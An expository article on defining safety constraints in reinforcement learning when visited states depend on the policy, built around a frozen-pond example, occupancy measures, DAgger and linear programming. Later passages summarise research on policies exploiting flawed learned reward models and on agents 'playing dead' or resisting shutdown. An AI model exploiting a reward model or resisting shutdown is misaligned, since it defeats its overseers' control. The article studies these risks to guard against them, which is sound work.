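# Specifying safety constraints in reinforcement learning when visited states depend on the policy

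## What do "policy", "visited states" and "safety constraint" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, data centre cooling and the later stages of training language models. When the program controls something breakable, its operators will also want it to stay within safety limits. They have to specify which situations those limits cover, which is difficult because the program's decisions determine which situations come up.

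In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* acts on an *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its limbs). The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. One such step is a *transition*. Transitions may involve chance, so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. If the probabilities of these outcomes depend only on the current state and action, the system is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

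A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) writes it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A policy is defined for every state, including states the agent never reaches.

An *episode* is one run from a starting state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a robot whose episode ends when it reaches its goal or falls over, and contrasts it with traffic control, which has no natural end. The same mathematics covers both cases if we treat an ending as an *absorbing* state, one that leads only to itself. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the episode, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away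 is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Murphy also interprets the discount as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction stops at each step.

### Four states and three policies

Picture a robot that works beside a frozen pond. It has four possible states:

- Depot: "wait" keeps the robot at Depot, and "walk" takes it to Edge.
- Edge: "back" takes it to Depot, and "forward" takes it to Ice.
- Ice: every action leads to Fallen.
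- Fallen: every action leads to Fallen again.

Every episode starts at Depot and nothing happens by chance. The designer has declared one state unsafe, Fallen. (Rewards are missing from the example because none of the definitions below needs them.)

Here are three policies. Policy A waits at Depot and would go forward at Edge. Policy B walks at Depot and goes forward at Edge. Policy C walks at Depot and goes back at Edge. Their actions on Ice make no difference. Policy A stays at Depot forever. Policy B visits Depot, Edge and Ice, then stays in Fallen forever. Policy C alternates between Depot and Edge.

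A and B have the same entry for Edge, "forward", which is a terrible action there. The robot takes it at the second step under B but never under A, because A's entry for Depot keeps the robot away from Edge.

The general formula shows where this dependence comes from. The probability of a particular sequence of states and actions $\tau$ is, leaving rewards aside,

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

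The environment determines the starting distribution $p_0$ and the transition probabilities $p$, and the agent's policy determines the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. Changing the policy changes the sequences, even though the pond stays the same.

### How often a policy visits each state

The crudest description of what a policy visits is a list: Depot for A, all four states for B, Depot and Edge for C. A list leaves out how much time the agent spends in each place, and for that the standard tool is the *occupancy measure*. In its normalised, discounted form it is

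$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The formula for $d^{\pi}(s)$ adds up the probability that an agent following the policy is in state $s$ at each time step, giving later steps less weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as the discounted share of visits to $s$. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front makes the shares sum to one across all states. Multiplying $d^{\pi}(s)$ by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the share for a *state-action pair*, which is an action together with the state in which the agent takes it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) starts from the state-action version and describes it as the discounted frequency of each pair.

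In the pond example with $\gamma = 0.9$, A is always at Depot, so Depot's share is $1$. B is at Depot at time 0, Edge at time 1 and Ice at time 2, so their shares are $0.1$, $0.1 \times 0.9$ and $0.1 \times 0.81$. Fallen's share is the remainder, $0.9^3 = 0.729$. For C, Depot's share is $0.1$ for the start plus $0.9$ times Edge's share, and Edge's share is $0.9$ times Depot's. Solving these two balance equations gives $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.526$ for Depot.

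| Policy | Depot | Edge | Ice | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| C | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0 | 0 |

B falls every time, so 0.729 is not the chance that B falls. On Murphy's second reading of the discount, the interaction has a 0.1 probability of stopping at each step, and 0.729 is the chance that it lasts long enough for B to fall. C's shares are not exactly half each because discounting gives more weight to early visits, and C starts at Depot.

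Papers define occupancy differently. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) leaves out the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so its occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, and B's entry for Fallen becomes 7.29. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) drop discounting and average over an ever longer run. On that definition, B has occupancy 1 on Fallen and 0 on everything else, because the walk across the ice takes finitely many steps, which contribute nothing to the average in the limit.

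### Unsafe states, lost states and unsafe actions

The state "fallen" is unsafe because the designer labelled it unsafe. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) think it is reasonable to ask engineers for such labels in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, since an engineer will usually know that a car should not be on the wrong side of the road or that a patient's blood glucose should not spike.

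Standing on ice is not on the list of unsafe states, and a robot there is still upright, but it will fall whatever it does. Thomas and colleagues call such a state *irrecoverable*. Their example is a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian in front of it but is moving too fast to stop, even under full braking. They do not ask the engineer to list irrecoverable states, since that would require knowledge of how the system moves. As *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out, once the designer has named the unsafe states, the dynamics alone determine which of the others are irrecoverable.

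The remaining states are *recoverable*: from each of them, the agent can act in a way that avoids every unsafe state for ever. In the pond example, it is easy to see that these are Depot and Edge, but bigger systems need a calculation. A recoverable state can still be close to an unsafe one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a helicopter diving towards the ground, which is fine as long as it can still pull out.

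*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) uses a simplified model of a gas turbine to show that irrecoverable states can have high rewards. The turbine's state consists of a fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and a level of "humming" $h$, a vibration that can wreck the machine. At each step the controller can raise the fuel by 0.05, cut it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming then becomes the larger of $2fh$ and $f/5$, calculated with the new $f$. More fuel raises the reward and more humming lowers it. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

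When the turbine reaches fuel 0.95 and humming 1, the controller earns a reward of about 3.6, three times the average of the best possible policy. A monitor that checked only the current reward would report unusually good performance. But under the turbine's equations, even if the controller then cuts fuel at every step, humming rises to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, and the reward at the fifth step is about −2.2. No other sequence of actions avoids this outcome, because extra fuel never adds enough reward to offset the extra humming.

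What about actions? "Forward" at Edge does not itself knock the robot over, and authors disagree about whether to call it unsafe. *SafeAdapt* (2026) labels an action unsafe if there is any chance at all that the very next state is an unsafe one. That is strict about chance, but it covers one step only, so "forward" at Edge passes, and the robot then finds itself on Ice with no safe action to choose. Thomas and colleagues also count actions that lead to irrecoverable states, and "forward" fails. The words for states vary just as much:

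| Source | Fallen | Ice | "Forward" at Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | safety violation | irrecoverable, and therefore "unsafe" | unsafe |
| Eisele and colleagues | failure state | "safe", but not viable | not viable |
| Hans and colleagues | end of a fatal transition | supercritical | supercritical |
| *SafeAdapt* | unsafe | not unsafe, but without a safe action | safe |

So Ice is "unsafe" in one paper and "safe" in another, even though both assume the same physics. It is probably least confusing to call a state unsafe only if the designer has declared it unsafe, and to call an action unsafe if it can lead to an unsafe state or an irrecoverable one. At the pond, the unsafe actions are then "forward" at Edge and every action on Ice.

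Hans and colleagues are even stricter about policies. In their scheme, "walk" at Depot is a "critical" action because it leads to a place where a disastrous choice is available. A safe policy may not take critical actions from a safe state, so C is not a safe policy, although it never falls. This seems too strict as a general rule because it would keep the robot at Depot forever, though it has some appeal for a turbine whose controller is still learning.

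### What a safety constraint is

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the common versions into one form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\pi) \le 0.$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward and $f$ is the safety constraint, which takes a whole policy as its input and returns a number. A policy is allowed if $f(\pi) \le 0$ and excluded otherwise. The agent looks for the allowed policy with the highest expected total reward.

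Researchers define $f$ in several ways. One limits the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states, which for B is 7.29, the unnormalised occupancy of Fallen. Another limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which for B is 1. A third requires a cost to stay below some threshold at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many real requirements are of this last kind. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and a low average drop rate doesn't make up for dropping one. At the pond the choice hardly matters, because if the designer tolerates no falls, A and C pass all three tests and B fails all three.

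Each of these tests scores a policy on the states the agent reaches by following it from the start. To test a classifier, the typical product of *supervised* learning, someone collects correctly labelled examples, such as photographs, that the classifier has not seen. If it mistakes a patch of ice for tarmac, the error does not change which photograph comes next. The tester can therefore choose all the photographs before the classifier exists and reuse them for the next classifier.

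This property can hold even when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. In a *contextual bandit*, which Murphy illustrates with a system that picks an advertisement for each web page, the agent's choices affect its reward but not which page comes next. The difficulty starts when actions change later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies this difficulty in programs that learn to copy an expert. Suppose the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, rather than about $T\epsilon$, because one mistake may take it to states that its training did not cover. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1.

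Ross and colleagues note that when the dynamics are unknown, we can't calculate which states a policy will visit and can only sample them by running the policy. Sampling the states that policy B visits therefore requires letting the robot fall.

Policy A passes every test so far, but it would walk onto the ice if placed at Edge. Published definitions disagree about whether such a policy is safe. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a policy safe if it never reaches an unsafe state from the states where episodes begin, so A is safe. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls a policy safe only if it avoids failure from every recoverable state, and Edge is recoverable, so A is not safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) gives each policy its own "feasible set", the states from which that policy avoids failure. This set contains only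 Depot for A, both Depot and Edge for C, and no states for B.

These definitions are all valid, but they apply the same requirement, "never fall", to different sets of states. This leaves open whether a safety requirement should cover the states this policy visits, every possible state, or a set the designer can choose before there is a policy to test.

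## Why does a safety test borrowed from supervised learning become circular?

A safety requirement for a classifier needs a distribution $D$ of inputs, a rule for which outputs are unacceptable, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The classifier $f$ passes if

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x)\ \text{is unacceptable}\big] \le \epsilon.$$

This is easy to test. A classifier with a true failure rate above $\epsilon$ has less than a $(1-\epsilon)^N$ chance of handling $N$ independent examples without a failure. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that chance is below 1% when $N = 459$. The tester doesn't need to know how the classifier works, but the examples must come from $D$, and $D$ must stay the same when the classifier changes.

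A policy's inputs are states and its outputs are actions. We can call an action "unacceptable" if it is unsafe in the sense of the previous section, meaning that it can lead to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. We still have to choose $D$.

### Three choices of distribution

The obvious distribution to test on is that of the states the policy itself visits. Policy A passes with a failure rate of zero because the test never reaches Edge and so never checks the policy's action there. Changing only the action at Depot, from "wait" to "walk", produces policy B, which falls every time, even though both actions are safe and Depot is the one state that the test covered thoroughly.

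The designer could instead fix $D$ in advance, using data from an earlier policy. If A collected the data, $D$ contains only Depot, and B gets a perfect score because "walk" is safe there. If C collected the data, 47% of the test inputs are Edge. B now fails, as it should, but A also fails because it would go forward at Edge, even though it never gets there. A test on a fixed distribution can therefore pass a policy that falls and reject one that doesn't.

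The strictest option is to require a safe action in every state, which removes the need to know which states the policy visits. But every action on Ice leads to Fallen, so every policy fails, including C. Excluding states with no safe action would make the requirement possible to meet, but someone would have to identify those states from the dynamics.

The table gives the share of test inputs on which each policy takes an unsafe action, with a discount factor of 0.9. Every action in Fallen counts as unsafe because the robot stays there.

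| Test inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own visits | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A's visits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C's visits | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 |
| All four states equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Does the policy fall? | no | yes | no |

Only the first row agrees with the last. For testing whether this particular policy will fall, the right distribution is over the states it visits itself.

### What is circular and what is not

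The definition isn't circular for one fixed policy, because adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that contain Fallen gives that policy's probability of failure. An expected-cost constraint is well defined for the same reason.

The test becomes circular when someone uses this number to check a policy or find a better one. A tester who doesn't know the dynamics can sample the states a policy visits only by running it, so testing whether the policy is safe to run requires running it. Collecting our 459 clean examples would take 459 trips to the pond, and a policy that falls on 1% of trips will, on average, first fall on the hundredth.

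Correcting a policy also causes trouble, because it changes the test set. Suppose an engineer watches B fall and changes its action at Edge to "back". The corrected policy is C, which divides its time among the states differently from B, so the engineer needs a new test. This works well at the pond, but in a larger system the corrected policy would go on to states that the old one always failed before reaching.

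Whether an action turns out well also depends on what the policy does afterwards. "Walk" at Depot is harmless under C, where the robot then goes back, but disastrous under B, where it then goes forward. A label such as "walking here did not lead to a fall" can therefore no longer hold once the policy changes.

Ross and colleagues write the learning problem as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

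where $\ell(s,\pi)$ is the loss of policy $\pi$ in state $s$. The policy appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. They point out that this makes the objective non-convex, even if the loss in each state is convex. In a convex problem, a mixture of two good solutions is at least as good as the average of the two. That fails at the pond. Mix A and C half and half in each state, so that the robot tosses a coin at Depot between "wait" and "walk" and another at Edge between "forward" and "back". Neither A nor C ever falls. The mixture is on the ice at the second step with probability 1/4, and sooner or later it is certain to fall.

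### How small errors compound

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell used the $T^2\epsilon$ bound from the previous section to show how much error can result from testing on the wrong distribution when a program imitates an expert. Their argument is short.

Let the expert and the copy start in the same state and face the same chance events. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy disagrees with the expert at step $t$, in states drawn from the expert's runs. A supervised test on the expert's data measures the average of these over $T$ steps, which is $\epsilon$. Until their first disagreement, the expert and the copy see exactly the same states, so the first disagreement happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the copy can lose at most 1 on each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps.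 The expected extra cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\ =\ T^2\epsilon.$$

In the earlier example, with 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the copy averages the full 10 mistakes only if all the errors come at the first step, which means it has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and then stays wrong for all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, the sum on the left is about 5.

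Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) which shows that this is more than a loose bound. In it, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training, the previous item is always correct. In use, it is the program's own last prediction, so a mistake carries over. Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items at the same error rate, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry over.

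Suppose instead that $\epsilon$ is the copy's error rate on the states that *it* visits. Let the copy make the first $k$ decisions and the expert make the rest, and increase $k$ one step at a time. Each increase hands the copy one more decision, in a state drawn from the copy's own distribution, and changes the outcome only if the copy and the expert disagree there. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the $T$ handovers together add at most $uT\epsilon$.

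If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. Otherwise, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. In the pond example, no expert can recover from a single "forward" at Edge. Measuring errors on the right distribution therefore helps a great deal with recoverable mistakes, but much less with the irrecoverable ones that a safety constraint is mainly meant to prevent.

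### Retraining until the data stop changing

To get a low error rate on the copy's own states, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert's runs and train a first policy to imitate them.
2. Run the current policy, optionally letting the expert make some of the decisions.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each state that the run visited.
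4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, return whichever policy did best in validation.

The test set still changes with every correction, but DAgger keeps the old data, so each new policy has to do well on all the states seen so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the policies has an error rate on its own states of at most $\epsilon_N + O(1/T)$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error, over all the collected distributions, of the best single policy in hindsight. The proof requires either a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) or another learning method with similar guarantees. The result is useful only if $\epsilon_N$ is small, meaning that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert in all of those states.

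DAgger was tested on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. A controller trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. A controller trained with an earlier method, SMILe, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a controller that never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further back, so the expert's data never showed how to get free.

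The kart learned to recover by getting into trouble first. Falling does no harm in the game, because the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track. In a real system, step 2 runs an unverified policy. Letting the expert make some of the decisions reduces the danger in the early rounds, but the expert eventually has to hand over control.

There is a more general theory of what happens when a model changes its own data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the case of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. If it charges high interest to applicants whom it considers risky, the high payments make default more likely. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss on its own data:

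$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A natural response to shifting data is to retrain on the latest batch, deploy the result, and repeat. If this settles down, it does so at a *performatively stable* model, one that is optimal on the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The distribution in this formula stays fixed while $\theta$ varies. The stability test therefore compares the deployed model with alternatives on the deployed model's data, though each alternative would have produced different data if deployed. A *performatively optimal* model instead minimises $PR$.

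Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable point and the optimum can differ. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\kappa\theta X$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Retraining after deploying $\theta$ gives $\mu+\kappa\theta$, so the stable point is $\mu/(1-\kappa)$, while minimising the performative risk gives $\mu/(1-2\kappa)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.25$, these are 0.267 and 0.4. For $X=+1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.767, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, but its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Its expected squared error is 0.170, against 0.179 for the stable model.

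The gap is small in that case, but it can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges to a *maximum* of the performative risk. In another example, the risk is convex and easy to minimise directly, yet the stable point can be arbitrarily far from optimal because it does not account for the model's influence on the data.

There may also be no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining on all the data so far, as DAgger does, gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, which converges to 0.5, the performative optimum.

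*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that its own data cannot show to be suboptimal. Policy A fits this description. Its data come only from waiting at Depot, where it makes no mistakes, so retraining on the latest data never corrects its entry for Edge.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the model. If $\kappa$ now denotes the largest shift in the data per unit change in the parameters, it must be less than the loss's strong convexity constant divided by its smoothness constant. If the loss also changes at a limited rate with the data, all stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to $\kappa$ of each other.

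Low sensitivity is plausible for a bank that adjusts its scores slightly, but much less plausible for an agent that makes many decisions in a row. Suppose policy A walks at Depot one time in ten instead of never. With a discount factor of 0.9, Depot's share of its visits drops from 1 to 0.526, so a change of 0.1 in one action probability moves almost half of the distribution. For very small changes, the shift is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in the probability. This multiplier is 9 here and 99 for a discount factor of 0.99, so the data become more sensitive to the policy as the agent looks further ahead.

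### What old data can guarantee about a new policy

One can limit how far a new policy departs from an old one with a known safety record, instead of running the new policy to find out whether it is safe. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives a safety guarantee from such a limit without requiring a model of the environment.

They begin by running a base policy many times and counting its violations, which gives an upper bound $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ on its probability of violating the safety property in an episode of $T$ steps. This is the supervised test from the start of the section, with whole episodes as the examples. Next, they require the new policy to satisfy

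$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \le\ \alpha\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Recall that the probability of a sequence is a product of policy factors and environment factors. The environment factors are the same for both policies. Each of the $T$ policy factors can grow by at most a factor of $\alpha$, so no sequence becomes more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely as before. Adding up over all the sequences that violate the property gives

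$$\Pr(\text{violation under } \pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ \alpha^T\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}.$$

At the pond, this rules out the change from A to B, because A never walks at Depot and so no finite $\alpha$ would allow B to walk there. But it also rules out C. A deterministic base policy allows no change at all, so Cloete and colleagues want a base policy that already varies its actions a good deal.

To enforce the limit, the method replaces the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. It can be applied to a policy already trained elsewhere or used while training the new policy.

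They tested both versions on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave $\epsilon_{\text{base}}=0.009$. Because $\alpha^T$ grows quickly with $T$, they made the robot decide ten times less often than usual and cut the maximum episode from 100 steps to 21. The bound still reaches 1 at about $\alpha=1.25$, where it no longer guarantees anything. At $\alpha=1.12$, the guaranteed violation probability is 0.1, and the robot reaches the goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0.

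The robot behaved far better than the bound guaranteed. A bound calculated afterwards from 1,000 test episodes stayed at around 0.025 from $\alpha = 1$ to $1.25$, starting above 0.009 because it rests on fewer episodes. For the policy trained with the limit in place, this later bound was still 0.025 at $\alpha=100$, and the average episode had fallen to 12.0 steps. The policy trained elsewhere, without regard for the hazard, got down to 11.3 steps, but its violations rose substantially and its average path at $\alpha=100$ went through the hazard.

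So the bound stops guaranteeing anything long before the behaviour goes wrong, at least in this task. But the later figures come from running the new policies, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. Longer episodes weaken the guarantee further. With 100 steps and the same $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$, the bound would reach 1 at about $\alpha=1.05$.

Without such a limit, training can push the new policy toward whatever scores highest, which is a concern when the reward is learned from data. In methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a *reward model* to predict how good each action is, then train a policy to score highly on it. The first step is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed distribution $D$ of state-action pairs. The second step moves the policy to a different distribution, where the reward model may be badly wrong.

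In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues work out when this can happen. They measure a policy's *regret*, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst). They call $D$ safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on $D$ leads to a policy with regret below some limit $L$.

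$D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and its state-action pairs have a combined weight of less than $\epsilon$ in $D$. A reward model can give those pairs a very high reward and be correct everywhere else. Its average error on $D$ is small because those pairs are rare in $D$, but it ranks the high-regret policy first. For example, if policy A collects the robot's data, the data contain only waiting at Depot. A reward model can then match every data point perfectly and still rank B first.

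More data coverage helps in principle. If $D$ gives some weight to every state-action pair, there is always an error level low enough to make it safe. Fluri and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon\ <\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J_R}{\operatorname{range} R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $\operatorname{range} R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for one step and $\operatorname{range} J_R$ is the gap between the best and worst policies' total discounted rewards. The condition is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible. The trouble is the minimum. A system with a million state-action pairs gives its rarest pair a weight of at most one in a million. With $L=0.1$, the reward model's average error would have to be below about $7\times10^{-8}$ of the reward range, even if the data were spread perfectly evenly.

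In some cases, no distribution is safe. Suppose there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair. The weights in $D$ add up to 1, so $D$ must give at least one of these policies a total weight of at most $\epsilon$. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as different languages, or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data can't cover every style well, and the reward model may overrate a style that rarely appears in the data. Penalising the policy for straying from a reference policy does not rule this out if the data give little enough weight to what some worst-case policy does.

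These are worst-case results. One misleading reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would be very unlikely to find it, and Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case in many settings. Still, the results mean that we can't infer from a low training error alone that the optimised policy is good.

### Small changes and sudden failures

Small enough changes may be harmless anyway. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this possibility for one safety property, that an agent eventually shuts down. They model shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave. They consider changes to the environment, such as the move from testing to deployment, rather than changes to the policy. They suggest comparing a language model with its fine-tuned version as future work. Still,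 changes to the environment and changes to the policy both shift the states that the agent visits.

One of their theorems covers all nearly optimal policies. Suppose every policy within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value in one environment shuts down within $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\epsilon/2$ of the best achievable value shuts down within $N+1$ steps on average, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states.

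The proviso is essential. Suppose we add a state that is almost identical to shutdown, except that one action gives the agent a small chance of escape. If every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state, the environment has barely changed, but no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down. The agent enters the new state, stays there for a long time, and then leaves. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead".

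Their other theorem is about a single fixed policy, such as a language model, whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input. For small enough changes to the environment, the theorem limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall. The limit depends on $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 that is closer to 1 the longer the agent tends to take to shut down. With one shutdown state, the maximum rate is 110 for $\lambda=0.9$ and 10,100 for $\lambda=0.99$, so the guarantee is weak for agents that are slow to shut down. Gunter and colleagues also warn that the changes the theorem covers may be impractically small, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first.

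This second theorem rules out sudden drops in the probability of reaching an absorbing state, but not sudden increases. An increase is welcome if the absorbing state is shutdown, but dangerous if it is a state like Fallen. Suppose the environment changes slightly, so that each time the robot waits at Depot, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sliding to Edge. Policy A goes forward at Edge, so its probability of eventually falling jumps from 0 to 1, even though the policy hasn't changed. Policy C already goes back at Edge, so it remains as safe as before.

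## Can the constraint be placed on the distribution of visited states?

In the previous section, we always chose a policy before finding out which states it visits. If we know the transition probabilities, we can solve for both at once by treating the occupancy measure as the unknown and then recovering the policy from it.

The usual setting is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which each state-action pair has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) show that a policy's expected total cost is the sum of each state-action pair's cost times its occupancy. The expected total cost is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, as is the reward, though the cost may be a complicated function of the policy.

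### A linear programme for the visits

Let $x(s,a)$ be the normalised, discounted occupancy of each pair, $r(s,a)$ its reward and $c(s,a)$ its cost. The problem is then a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a} x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',\\
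& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le c_{\max},\\
& x(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the average reward per step. Dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives the usual discounted total. The cost limit $c_{\max}$ is also per step.

The next line contains the *flow equations*, one for each state. The left side is the share of visits that $s'$ receives. The right side adds up the contributions from episodes that start in $s'$ and from transitions into $s'$ from any state. Without these equations, the solver could assign every visit to the state-action pair with the highest reward, whether or not the agent can reach that state. The equations also force the shares to sum to 1, as adding them up over all states shows.

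The remaining lines impose the cost limit and rule out negative visits. Once the solver has found $x$, the policy follows by division:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If Depot accounts for 60% of all visits and waiting at Depot for 45%, the robot should wait there three times out of four.

The pond has four flow equations. With $\gamma=0.9$, and writing $x(\text{Ice})$ and $x(\text{Fallen})$ for the totals over all actions there, they are

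$$
\begin{aligned}
x(\text{wait})+x(\text{walk}) &= 0.1+0.9\,[x(\text{wait})+x(\text{back})],\\
x(\text{back})+x(\text{forward}) &= 0.9\,x(\text{walk}),\\
x(\text{Ice}) &= 0.9\,x(\text{forward}),\\
x(\text{Fallen}) &= 0.9\,[x(\text{Ice})+x(\text{Fallen})].
\end{aligned}
$$

If the designer sets the limit on Fallen to zero, the last equation forces $x(\text{Ice})$ to be zero, and the one above it then forces $x(\text{forward})$ to be zero. The solution therefore avoids the ice and the step onto it, even though the designer labelled only Fallen.

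The change of variable also deals with the non-convexity that Ross and colleagues pointed out. Policies A and C never fall, but when we mixed them half and half in each state, the resulting policy was certain to fall. If we average their occupancies instead, waiting has an occupancy of 0.5, walking 0.263 and going back 0.237. Dividing as above gives a policy that walks 34% of the time when at Depot and always goes back at Edge. It never falls, because A never visits Edge and so contributes nothing to the average there.

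This removes the circularity in the sense that we don't have to run a policy to find out which states it visits. We can compute both the policy and its visits from the same $x$, and the flow equations keep them consistent. But those equations contain the transition probabilities, so the method only works if we have them.

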